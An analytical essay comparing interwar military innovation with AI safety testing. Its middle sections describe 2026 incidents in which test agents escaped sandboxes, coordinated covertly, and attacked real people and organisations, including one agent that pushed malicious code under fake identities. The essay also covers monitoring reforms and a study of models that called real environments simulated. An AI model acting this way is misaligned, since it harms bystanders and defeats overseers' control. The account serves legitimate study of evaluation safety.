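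The army also studied tactics much more seriously than strategy. It entered the next war with excellent methods for winning battles but, as Murray has often argued, a poor grasp of supply, intelligence and what it would take to beat a coalition of larger economies. Those weaknesses had contributed greatly to its defeat in the first war.

### The Kirke Committee

George Milne, then head of the British army, appointed a committee under Lieutenant-General Walter Kirke in 1932 to study the official accounts of the war and report whether the army's manuals and training applied the lessons properly. The committee finished within the year, and some of its criticism was blunt. Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, who succeeded Milne in 1933, circulated a milder version of its report to the army. Murray treats this as suppression.

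The historian David French judges the army less harshly in *Raising Churchill's Army* (2000). He points out that it had used the experience of the war to revise its main manual, the *Field Service Regulations*, several times before Kirke started work. The gap of more than thirteen years therefore makes the British seem more neglectful than they were, although no earlier British study matched Seeckt's in size.

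The French case weakens the comparison further. France won the war, yet its army issued a new manual in October 1921, as quickly as Germany did. The French manual put firepower first and led towards the methodical battle, so France drew a different lesson from the war than Germany did. The German army also learned from a victory. After it beat Poland in 1939, its senior commanders wrote critical reports on their own troops and spent the winter retraining them.

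So an army can learn quickly without losing. Defeat may still make quick learning more likely, but the four cases differ in too many other ways to show by how much.

### What a shock changes

A shock can discredit an old practice, free resources for a new one, or both, but people still argue about which lesson to draw. The American response to the fall of France in June 1940 shows why we should distinguish these effects.

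In July 1940, less than three weeks after the French armistice, the US Army put its tanks under a single Armored Force. It had previously divided them between the infantry and the cavalry, an arrangement that France's defeat had discredited. That same month Congress voted to expand the Navy by about 70 per cent. The threat had made money available, although nothing had discredited the Navy's practice. Congress authorised both 18 carriers and seven battleships, which left unsettled the argument about which kind of ship mattered more.

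### The incidents of July 2026

AI testing had a series of shocks within two weeks. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face. In August METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

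Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Forkast names Irregular as the outside partner that had built the evaluations. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

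In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and had a model examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. They found nothing else as serious.

AISI's own incident took place between these two disclosures. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

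In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

OpenAI's agents had escaped, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards so that it could measure the most the models could do.

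People immediately drew different lessons from the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). She thought talk of models "going rogue" hid the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes nobody had authorised, although the companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise the models' power.

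Mitchell's lesson leads to better-secured tests, and Hobbhahn's to new tests of how models choose to behave. Anthropic began with a view close to Mitchell's and later added Hobbhahn's. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By 9 September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they said they believed.

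### How often a short test would have missed it

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of about 8 per cent. If each run independently had that chance of producing an unsanctioned action, 20 runs would produce none about 18 per cent of the time (0.918²⁰). A tester would need about 35 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The combined rate does not show the large differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5.

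| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that 20 runs would show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 56% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | Unknown |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 18% |

Twenty runs would almost certainly have caught Mythos 5 but would probably have missed GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, but even if they all behaved alike, their true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

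The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. A single bad run can therefore make others more likely, so the percentages in the table are less precise than they look.

Rates from one test may not carry over to another. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 23,500. Many of those transcripts came from easier tasks or weaker models, and the search missed some cases, so this rate can differ from another test's without contradicting it. Someone reading a sample of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed all six runs.

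### AISI's pause and reforms

AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It published its report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, and promised three changes:

- Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, where before they had allowed it by default in this kind of test.
- Monitoring software watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
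- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a solution by the intended route.

The monitoring change was a response to a complaint from the government's own cyber experts. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

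AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made the changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, announced that the institute had finished the first phase and could resume most of its evaluations. Several AISI teams had worked on the reforms, with help from the NCSC. This shock seems to have freed staff time more than money.

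The response was much faster than most of the interwar ones.

| Shock | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's defeat, November 1918 | Seeckt's committees, then the first part of a manual | 13 months, then nearly two years more |
| The First World War, for Britain | Kirke Committee | More than 13 years |
| Fall of France, June 1940 | US Armored Force | Less than three weeks |
| AISI's incident, 28 July 2026 | Tests stopped, then mostly resumed under new rules | About an hour, then nine weeks |

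The comparison makes AISI look better than it should, because AISI had a smaller job. It changed the settings and supervision of some of its tests, while Seeckt's officers changed how an army fought. AISI also could have had another incident the next day if it carried on, whereas Britain in 1919 expected no major war for ten years. The Armored Force may be the closest match. It was a quick reorganisation with an obvious purpose, and the Army then spent years working out how to use it.

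At the same time, Anthropic began asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These include isolating the test from the internet by default, telling the model what is out of bounds, and stopping any run that breaks the rules. AISI tests models in this way, so Anthropic was presumably setting conditions for a government body that tests its models. The conditions seem sensible, but a developer that can set them could later set less sensible ones.

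AISI also did not fully control its return to testing. When it resumed work on 1 October, the White House's request that developers withhold new models from it was apparently still in force. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) gives 11 October as the date of the report that the request had been withdrawn.

### The warnings before the incident

AISI had published several relevant warnings. In March 2026 it introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and in April it described the sandboxed agent that worked out where it was. On 7 July its engineers explained how they used models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. On 21 July it published its study of cheating, in which a model given an impossible task kept trying until it set off a security alert.

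The unsanctioned actions began four days later, on 25 July. Some of the agents again had a faulty task, because AISI had worded the instructions wrongly in a number of runs. Those agents had reason to believe they could succeed only by going outside the task. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the problem properly.

The earlier warnings were mostly about slightly different problems. Testing whether an agent can break out of a sandbox is of little use when the testers have deliberately left it a way out. AISI had treated cheating mainly as a threat to the accuracy of its results, so it relied on staff to read transcripts before publication. That review protects published scores, but it comes too late to protect a stranger whom an agent contacts during the test.

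AISI gives a more basic reason. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had made the same kind of error with its old cap on computing, but discovered that one through experiment rather than an incident.

OpenAI's disclosure should have been the clearest warning, since it described agents attacking a real company during a cyber test. Anthropic paused its tests two days later, but AISI continued testing until its own alert. AISI has not publicly explained why. Its staff may have thought that an escape from a sealed environment had little to do with agents that already had permission to use the internet, or they may have needed more than a few days to review their own tests.

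French commanders also had a warning in 1938, when General André-Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the river Meuse in 60 hours. Maurice Gamelin considered the scenario too pessimistic, but in May 1940 the Germans reached the river in about that time. Neither warning indicated when the event would come, but both described its main features well enough to justify a modest precaution.

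Anthropic missed its own warnings in a different way. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. By then the January incident had been recorded in its transcripts for months.

Not all other evaluators learned from these three organisations in time. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, more than two months after AISI published its lessons. During a test by a company called Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. Governments have since begun to write the lessons down for others, and Australia's cyber security agency has published the guidance *Securing AI testing environments*.

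### Why newer Claude models behaved better

AISI's staff wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation from a point just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer it had attacked was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although it increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

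The last result is relevant to the new rules for testers. Clear instructions probably prevent most of this behaviour, but they cannot replace closing the connection. The researchers put the instruction in the agent's summary of its earlier work, where it may have carried less weight than in the original task.

They then built a new evaluation from 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on it. In 60 per cent of attempts, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. Anthropic had separately simulated a similar incident, and its later models attacked less often in both tests.

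| Model | Attacks in AISI's test | Harmful actions in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why the attacks became rarer in newer models. Anthropic thinks that changes to its training probably reduced the biased reasoning behind them. It reports that adding more exercises in good behaviour to a model's training lowered biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training. AISI does not confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its attempts.

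Both explanations could be true. Anthropic has better evidence about training, since AISI cannot see how the company trains its models, but Anthropic measured biased reasoning, not attacks. It also has an interest in the more reassuring explanation. In its own figures, two models almost never attack in one simulation but do so nearly a third of the time in another, so it is not clear that they have become safe. Nobody yet knows which simulation is closer to ordinary use. Anthropic is also wary of its result because its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

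AISI's position seems safer for now, because testers who wrongly credit training may relax their precautions around models that have only become better at detecting tests.

The improvement was also limited to Anthropic's models. In AISI's test, the attack rate rose across successive OpenAI models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because its written reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its attempts the model correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated.

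### Courts, regulators and candour

Governments reacted more slowly than the testers, and mostly to the companies. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are sponsoring an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year.

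California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has the power to do this, because the AI Act exempts research, and testing an unreleased model may count as research.

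Legal pressure could push companies to test more safely, but it could also make them disclose less. A court deciding whether an incident was foreseeable will look for earlier warnings, and a company that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes its findings will supply them. The British army had a milder version of this problem in 1932, when Kirke's committee could be frank partly because few people would read its report. A cautious lawyer might discourage Anthropic from repeating work like its search of 481 million transcripts, which it described publicly.

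AISI is less exposed because it is part of a government and neither California nor the Commission has named it as a target. This makes it easier for AISI to be candid, but it also means that nobody outside Britain is pressing it to change.

### Whether the reforms changed what AISI tests

The three promised changes are mostly about security. They govern how AISI runs tests without causing harm, and an institute could adopt all of them without changing the questions it asks.

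There are signs of a wider change. On 28 September, before finishing its security work, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra from the new evaluation, which measures whether a model stays within its task when an unauthorised route is available. Earlier cyber tests had mainly measured whether a model could complete the task. The new evaluation's scenarios imitate the incident, so the incident clearly shaped its design. But AISI had published tests for misaligned behaviour in November 2025 and April 2026, so the shock extended work that was already under way.

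It has also changed its advice on interpreting test results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Before July, a tester might reasonably have dismissed such behaviour as play-acting. Mythos 5's reasoning had also described its situation as simulated, but its target was a real person.

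The security changes may affect elicitation too, though AISI has published no figures on this. Criminals can use the internet, so an agent tested without it may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. Scores from before and after July may not be directly comparable.

AISI's hacking tests have meanwhile become harder. On 2 December, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network where AISI had planted no attack route. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) names the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI was already comparing an old network with a new one when the July incident happened, so it might well have built a harder one anyway.

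Zero Energy is slightly at odds with one of AISI's lessons. After July, AISI promised to check that each task could be solved by the intended route, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way round it. Zero Energy's network has no planted route, so there is no intended solution to check. AISI therefore has to rely much more on its new monitoring and network controls, at least until a model shows that a solution exists.

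The decisions that follow from AISI's tests have changed least. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. In it, AISI offered to help developers agree on better practices but did not ask for the power to require them. No public record shows that a developer has delayed or restricted a model because of how it behaved in AISI's new evaluation.

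## When new doctrine makes an organisation weaker

AISI's new limits on internet access made its cyber tests safer, but they may have made its scores a poorer guide to what a criminal could do. Most reforms involve some loss, and sometimes it is larger than the gain. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, studied armed forces weakened by such reforms in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, and in *Dangerous Changes*, a 2022 article in *International Security*.

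### Why a service gambles

Kuo starts from a commitment-resource gap, in which a service's tasks grow while its money and manpower shrink or fail to keep pace. Politicians could close the gap by giving up commitments or spending more, but both are unpopular, so the service looks for a new capability that would do the whole job cheaply. To pay for it, officers cut older capabilities before anyone has shown that the new one works. When war comes, the new capability cannot do the job alone, and the enemy exploits the loss of the old ones. Combat units then have to relearn the older methods under fire.

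An invented example shows why sensible officers might take such a gamble. Suppose a service needs a strength of 100 to meet its commitments, and has 60. Gradual improvement would certainly bring it to 70. A radical reform has a one-in-five chance of bringing it to 110, and otherwise leaves it at 40. The reform produces an average strength of 54, which is worse than doing nothing. But only the reform could meet the commitments, so officers may well choose it if ministers judge them by those commitments. If ministers asked for only 70, gradual improvement would be enough and officers would have no reason to take the risk.

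Kuo expects the most trouble when commitments grow and resources shrink at the same time. Proposals become more radical, and officers interpret thin evidence generously and listen less to critics. When the gap between commitments and resources is smaller, a service has more time to test new methods and less reason to abandon old ones. Kuo presents these effects as likely rather than certain, which is reasonable but makes his theory harder to refute with a single case.

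### Britain's experiments with armour

After 1918 the British army had a larger empire to garrison than before the war, a rebellion in Ireland and, from 1925, a treaty obligation to help guarantee Germany's western borders. It had fewer soldiers than in 1914 and less money in real terms. Henry Wilson, then head of the army, complained in 1920 that it was "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". From 1919 to 1932 the Cabinet told the services to assume there would be no major war for ten years.

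J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart argued that tanks could take over most of the work of infantry, artillery and cavalry. In a major war, fast tanks would drive past the enemy's front and destroy his headquarters and supplies. In the empire, a few mobile units could replace many scattered garrisons. Fuller thought that one new division would be worth at least four old ones, an attractive claim to an army short of men.

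The army tried some of these ideas with its Experimental Mechanised Force, formed on 1 May 1927. It was a brigade of tanks, armoured cars, motorised machine-gunners, artillery and engineers. In its main exercise that year, it had to seize high ground before an infantry division and a cavalry brigade did. The infantry marched through the night and arrived first. In 1928 the same infantry division, now with some tanks and extra guns, held the mechanised force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.

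These results did not show that armour was useless. John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, said he had planned the 1928 ones to show the force's limitations. Many of its vehicles were unsuitable, and tanks broke down even on short journeys. The army could not afford much better, because one experimental medium tank could cost more than a year's budget for tank experiments.

Liddell Hart concluded that slower units had held the tanks back, and that the answer was a force made up almost entirely of tanks. He also objected to the defenders' use of flags to represent anti-tank guns. He argued that a flag costs almost nothing, while a real gun needs a tractor and an ammunition trailer, so no infantry division could afford many of them. This was a fair criticism of the test, but he did not apply it to the absence of real shells, which favoured the tanks. By 1941 the German army had plenty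 of anti-tank guns.

George Milne, who headed the army by then, largely agreed with the advocates of armour. The army disbanded the force early in 1929 and that year issued a manual by Charles Broad, another tank officer, describing brigades of light and medium tanks without the other arms. After a mixed force failed in the 1934 exercise, many tank officers blamed its commander, George Lindsay, and preferred Percy Hobart's tank brigade. The last plan for an armoured division before the war included only one infantry battalion, compared with the standard four later in the war.

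The British army neglected a capability it had already proved. In 1918 its infantry advanced behind carefully timed artillery fire, with tanks and aircraft in support, and broke through deep German defences. Its manuals still taught cooperation between the arms in the 1920s, but the army stopped trying to build permanent formations that combined them in balanced numbers.

### The Desert War

German troops under Erwin Rommel began landing in Libya in February 1941. The British usually had more tanks, and Hobart had trained their most experienced armoured division in the Egyptian desert, where fast tanks had plenty of room to manoeuvre.

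| Battle | Date | Result for the British |
|---|---|---|
| Battleaxe | June 1941 | Failed to reach besieged Tobruk and lost about half their tanks |
| Crusader | November–December 1941 | Relieved Tobruk, with very heavy tank losses |
| Gazala | May–June 1942 | Lost the battle, then Tobruk |
| First Alamein | July 1942 | Stopped Rommel's advance, but their own attacks mostly failed |
| Alam Halfa | August–September 1942 | Repelled Rommel's last offensive in Egypt |
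| Second Alamein | October–November 1942 | Won decisively |

German tanks worked closely with anti-tank guns. They often pulled back to draw British tanks towards a line of hidden guns, while Rommel saved his tanks for easier targets such as supply columns. Artillery could have suppressed the guns, and infantry could have found them, but the British armoured brigades had little practice working with either. British infantry relied on tanks to protect them from German tanks, so in the Crusader battle British commanders spread their armour out and lost much of the benefit of having more tanks.

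Chen (2026), in *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, summarises Kuo's case as one in which German forces annihilated British armoured brigades that lacked supporting arms. This overstates the German success, since the British relieved Tobruk during the campaign. The brigades were also not made up entirely of tanks. By October 1940 an armoured brigade was supposed to have 166 tanks and one battalion of motorised infantry. In February 1942 the army in the Middle East gave each brigade an artillery regiment whose weapons included 16 anti-tank guns. The British still lost at Gazala a few months later, which suggests that adding the missing units was not enough unless all the units had trained together.

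That training came in the summer and autumn. At Alam Halfa British tanks stayed in prepared positions and let the Germans attack into the combined fire of tanks, anti-tank guns and artillery. Before Second Alamein Bernard Montgomery had his infantry, gunners and engineers rehearse an assault much like those of 1918. He expected the battle to last 10 to 12 days and his army to suffer about 13,000 casualties, and both estimates were close.

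### Rival explanations for the defeats

The simplest alternative to Kuo's explanation is poverty. A poor army buys bad tanks and has few chances to practise with them. Kuo answers that the Germans had even less experience, because the Treaty of Versailles had banned them from owning tanks, yet they developed a better doctrine. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since Hitler began spending heavily on rearmament in 1933. Poverty is also part of Kuo's own explanation, so he has to show that it did harm by distorting doctrine, and not just by leaving crews with bad equipment.

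Equipment clearly mattered, because the main gun on most British tanks in 1941 had no high-explosive shell and crews struggled to hit back at anti-tank guns from a distance. They therefore depended on artillery more than the Germans did, which made a doctrine of fighting without artillery especially harmful.

Elizabeth Kier and others blame the army's culture, in which many officers valued regimental life and ceremony above technical skill. Kuo replies that senior officers accepted mechanisation and disagreed mainly about its pace. Even cavalry regiments that had lost their horses often worked hard to make armoured vehicles a success, partly to secure their own future. Some historians still describe the army as conservative and its doctrine as confused. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can be radical about its tank brigades while staying conservative about the infantry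 and artillery that should support them.

Kuo argues that Rommel's skill is a weaker explanation because he commanded the Germans for most of the period, both when the British were losing and when they began to win. But other things changed in the summer of 1942. Rommel's supply lines grew much longer, and in July he lost his best radio-interception unit. The British received better anti-tank guns and American Sherman tanks, and at Second Alamein they had about twice as many tanks as their opponents. The British recovery alone therefore cannot show that going back to older methods made the difference.

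The complaints of 1941 and 1942 are better evidence for Kuo's argument, because commanders made them before anyone had a theory to defend. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, objected that the armoured corps behaved like an army of its own. Rommel noticed the same separation from the other side. Doctrine very probably made British armour weaker than a force of its size should have been, though nobody can say how many of the defeats it caused.

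### Why scholars overlooked harmful changes

Most theories of military innovation try to explain why a service changes or fails to change. Kuo complains that scholars have assumed that change helps. Stephen Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and reported finding none. Adam Grissom noted in 2006 that hardly anyone in the field studied reforms that had made a force worse. A study of only successful reforms may explain what gets reforms adopted but cannot explain what makes them useful.

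Rosen had at least one possible example available, since Andrew Bacevich had already published his book on the US Army's pentomic divisions of the 1950s, which the Army began to replace only a few years later. Kuo includes them in *Military Magic*, along with the US Navy's and Air Force's preparations for strategic air war before they had to fight in Korea. He concludes that innovation is "not a trustworthy measure of military power".

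Others had raised parts of this argument. In 2016 Andrews and Macdonald warned in War on the Rocks that enthusiasm for the Pentagon's new technologies could hide their drawbacks, and a later essay there used the word "misinnovation" for new methods that led to disaster. Tuck (2023) cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that people managing complex problems did better when they changed course less, asked "why" more often and tested their assumptions more carefully. Tuck infers that the quality of changes matters more than their number. He also quotes Posen's early warning that neither innovation nor stability is good in itself.

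The Modern War Institute notes in an essay on "pro-innovation bias" that people can judge a new method's usefulness only once adoption is complete. But they have to decide whether to adopt it before then. *On optimism about new military technologies* (2026) recommends independent review and phased investment, neither of which requires hindsight. An outsider can also ask what a reform adds, what it drops, and whether anyone tested the replacement before dropping the old method.

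### Revisions to company safety frameworks

Those questions suit safety frameworks well, because developers publish each version and usually list the main changes. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Kuo writes only about armed forces, so applying his theory to these frameworks is an inference.

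| Revision | Added | Dropped or loosened | Was the replacement tested first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance; testing at least every three months, now six | Partly, through a year of using the old rules |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels; an approach to deceptive models | Fixed intervals between tests | No public test |
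| OpenAI, April 2025 | More automated tests; new categories for research | Persuasion as a tracked risk; some tests of retrained models | Partly, since experts still check some results |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Little | Protection of model files against some insiders | No public test |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; models that resist shutdown; wider review of internal use | Little | Less relevant, since little was replaced |
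| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, safety goals and some outside review | The commitment to pause alone | Partly, through one pilot report |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for its 2024 changes. It said that defining a whole level in advance added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It also wanted to avoid rushed elicitation, and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. A longer interval might well produce better tests, but a model can improve a great deal in the extra three months.

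OpenAI's revision comes closer to Kuo's pattern. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to do work that had taken months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and its new framework relied on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Its testers had less time for each model and more models to test, though the company was not short of money. Unlike the British army, OpenAI kept the older method available, since the framework also provides for deeper investigations by experts.

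OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it thought its rules on model behaviour and political use could address the risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two risks are similar enough to suggest that the developers disagreed about the evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention that it had reduced its testing of retrained models. The new version required those tests mainly for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release.

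OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to stay more protective than the rival. The clause may be realistic, but a developer that expects its competitors to be careless can now plan for lower standards.

The timing of the May 2025 revision is the hardest to defend. Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, then about a week later announced that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic may have been right that few companies could stop such an insider, but it would have been more convincing to say that the company did not yet meet the original standard.

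### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause training or release if a model's abilities advanced faster than the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while rivals carried on would not help anyone. The company added that test results were often ambiguous near a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone.

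The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still says the company will delay a model in some circumstances, chiefly if it believes it is leading the AI race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, but it gives the company much more discretion not to pause.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the statement's main charge is that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers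 also cited the removal of the pause commitment. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from people who wanted slower AI development and some who wanted it faster.

Kaplan's argument from February is also the company's best answer to the statement. If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will build the strongest models. But each developer can say the same about the others, as OpenAI's clause on rivals already shows, and then none has a reason to stop first.

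Kuo's theory fits this revision badly in one respect, because British officers gave up methods that had won battles in 1918, while Anthropic gave up a promise it had never had to keep. The link between thresholds and safeguards was the part of the old policy that had been used in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

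A promise to pause can be useful even if it is never carried out. Managers who know that a late safeguard will delay a release have a strong reason to finish the safeguard. Anthropic credited its old policy with pushing it to develop better protections. By weakening the promise, it may have lost some of that pressure, and outsiders would have difficulty seeing the loss.

Anthropic did try out the replacement in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed it. The pilot showed that the company could write a detailed report and accept outside criticism, but not that a worrying report would stop a release, which was the purpose of the old commitment. METR's later doubts about the early warning threshold would have been a good test of that, but no public record shows how Anthropic responded.

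No public evidence yet shows that the revision has caused harm. To show harm, critics would need to identify a model released under the new policy that the old one would have held back. The July incidents do not qualify, because they came from badly controlled tests, and the old policy does not seem to have set rules for the networks that outside testers used. The critics are therefore arguing that the revision weakens a safeguard against future danger. Their concern is legitimate, but they do not have the kind of evidence Kuo had after the Desert War.

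### Workload at the safety institutes

AISI's tasks have grown quickly. Since it was founded in 2023, it has taken on criminal misuse, research grants, coordinating the international network and, after July 2026, rebuilding its own test environment. But its resources have grown too, from just over 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 about a year later. ABC News's comparison with the American centre implies a budget of around $80 million a year. The gap between AISI's tasks and its resources looks like the milder kind, in which Kuo would expect gradual change and continued testing.

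The scarcest resource may be the attention of skilled staff. AISI's study of agent transcripts covered 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 1,065 hours to read them all, or more than six months of full-time work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's warning about overstretching technical staff seems justified, even though they give no workload figures.

AISI has responded partly by handing work to automated graders, which its experts check on samples of 50 answers. These checks risk shrinking gradually. A sample of 50 will usually reveal a grader that is wrong a tenth of the time, since the chance that it grades all 50 correctly is about half a per cent (0.9⁵⁰). If the grader is wrong one time in a hundred, the sample will contain no grading mistakes about 60 per cent of the time.

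AISI has not obviously abandoned its older tests either. It still reported results from chemistry and biology questions in December 2025, long after it began testing agents. It also kept its old token cap for measuring trends. The clearest thing it has given up is work on bias and freedom of speech, which ministers chose to drop and no new test replaced.

The American centre looks more like the interwar British army. It has taken on more developers and foreign models with a much smaller budget than AISI's. Because it no longer publishes its research, outsiders can't see how it copes with the extra work. It may have dropped useful tests or found better ones.

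Outsiders could more easily tell whether a change in testing had done harm if the institutes published a list of retired tests, with the reason for each, and occasionally ran an old test on a new model. If the old test detected something its replacement had missed, that would be direct evidence of harm. A set of questions is easy to keep and run again, but a panel of experts or a group of laboratory volunteers is much harder to bring back once its members have moved on, so an institute should want stronger evidence before disbanding one.

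## Differences between interwar forces and safety institutes

If an institute kept its old tests because British tank officers gave up working methods too early, it would be assuming that the same causes operate in both settings. The historian Richard Overy is cautious about such comparisons even within military history. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of a book by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, Overy (2024) finds that the book's historical cases, including German armour and American carriers, are of limited use for understanding today's precision weapons. AI testing has even less in common with interwar military innovation, though the differences matter more for some conclusions than for others.

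### Tempo

Daniels writes in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* that the US Navy took roughly two decades to adapt to the carrier. During that time, finding and correcting a single fault could take years.

| Revision | Began with | Reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy's rules for landing aircraft | Convoy game, early 1924 | New War College rules, 1929 | About 5 years |
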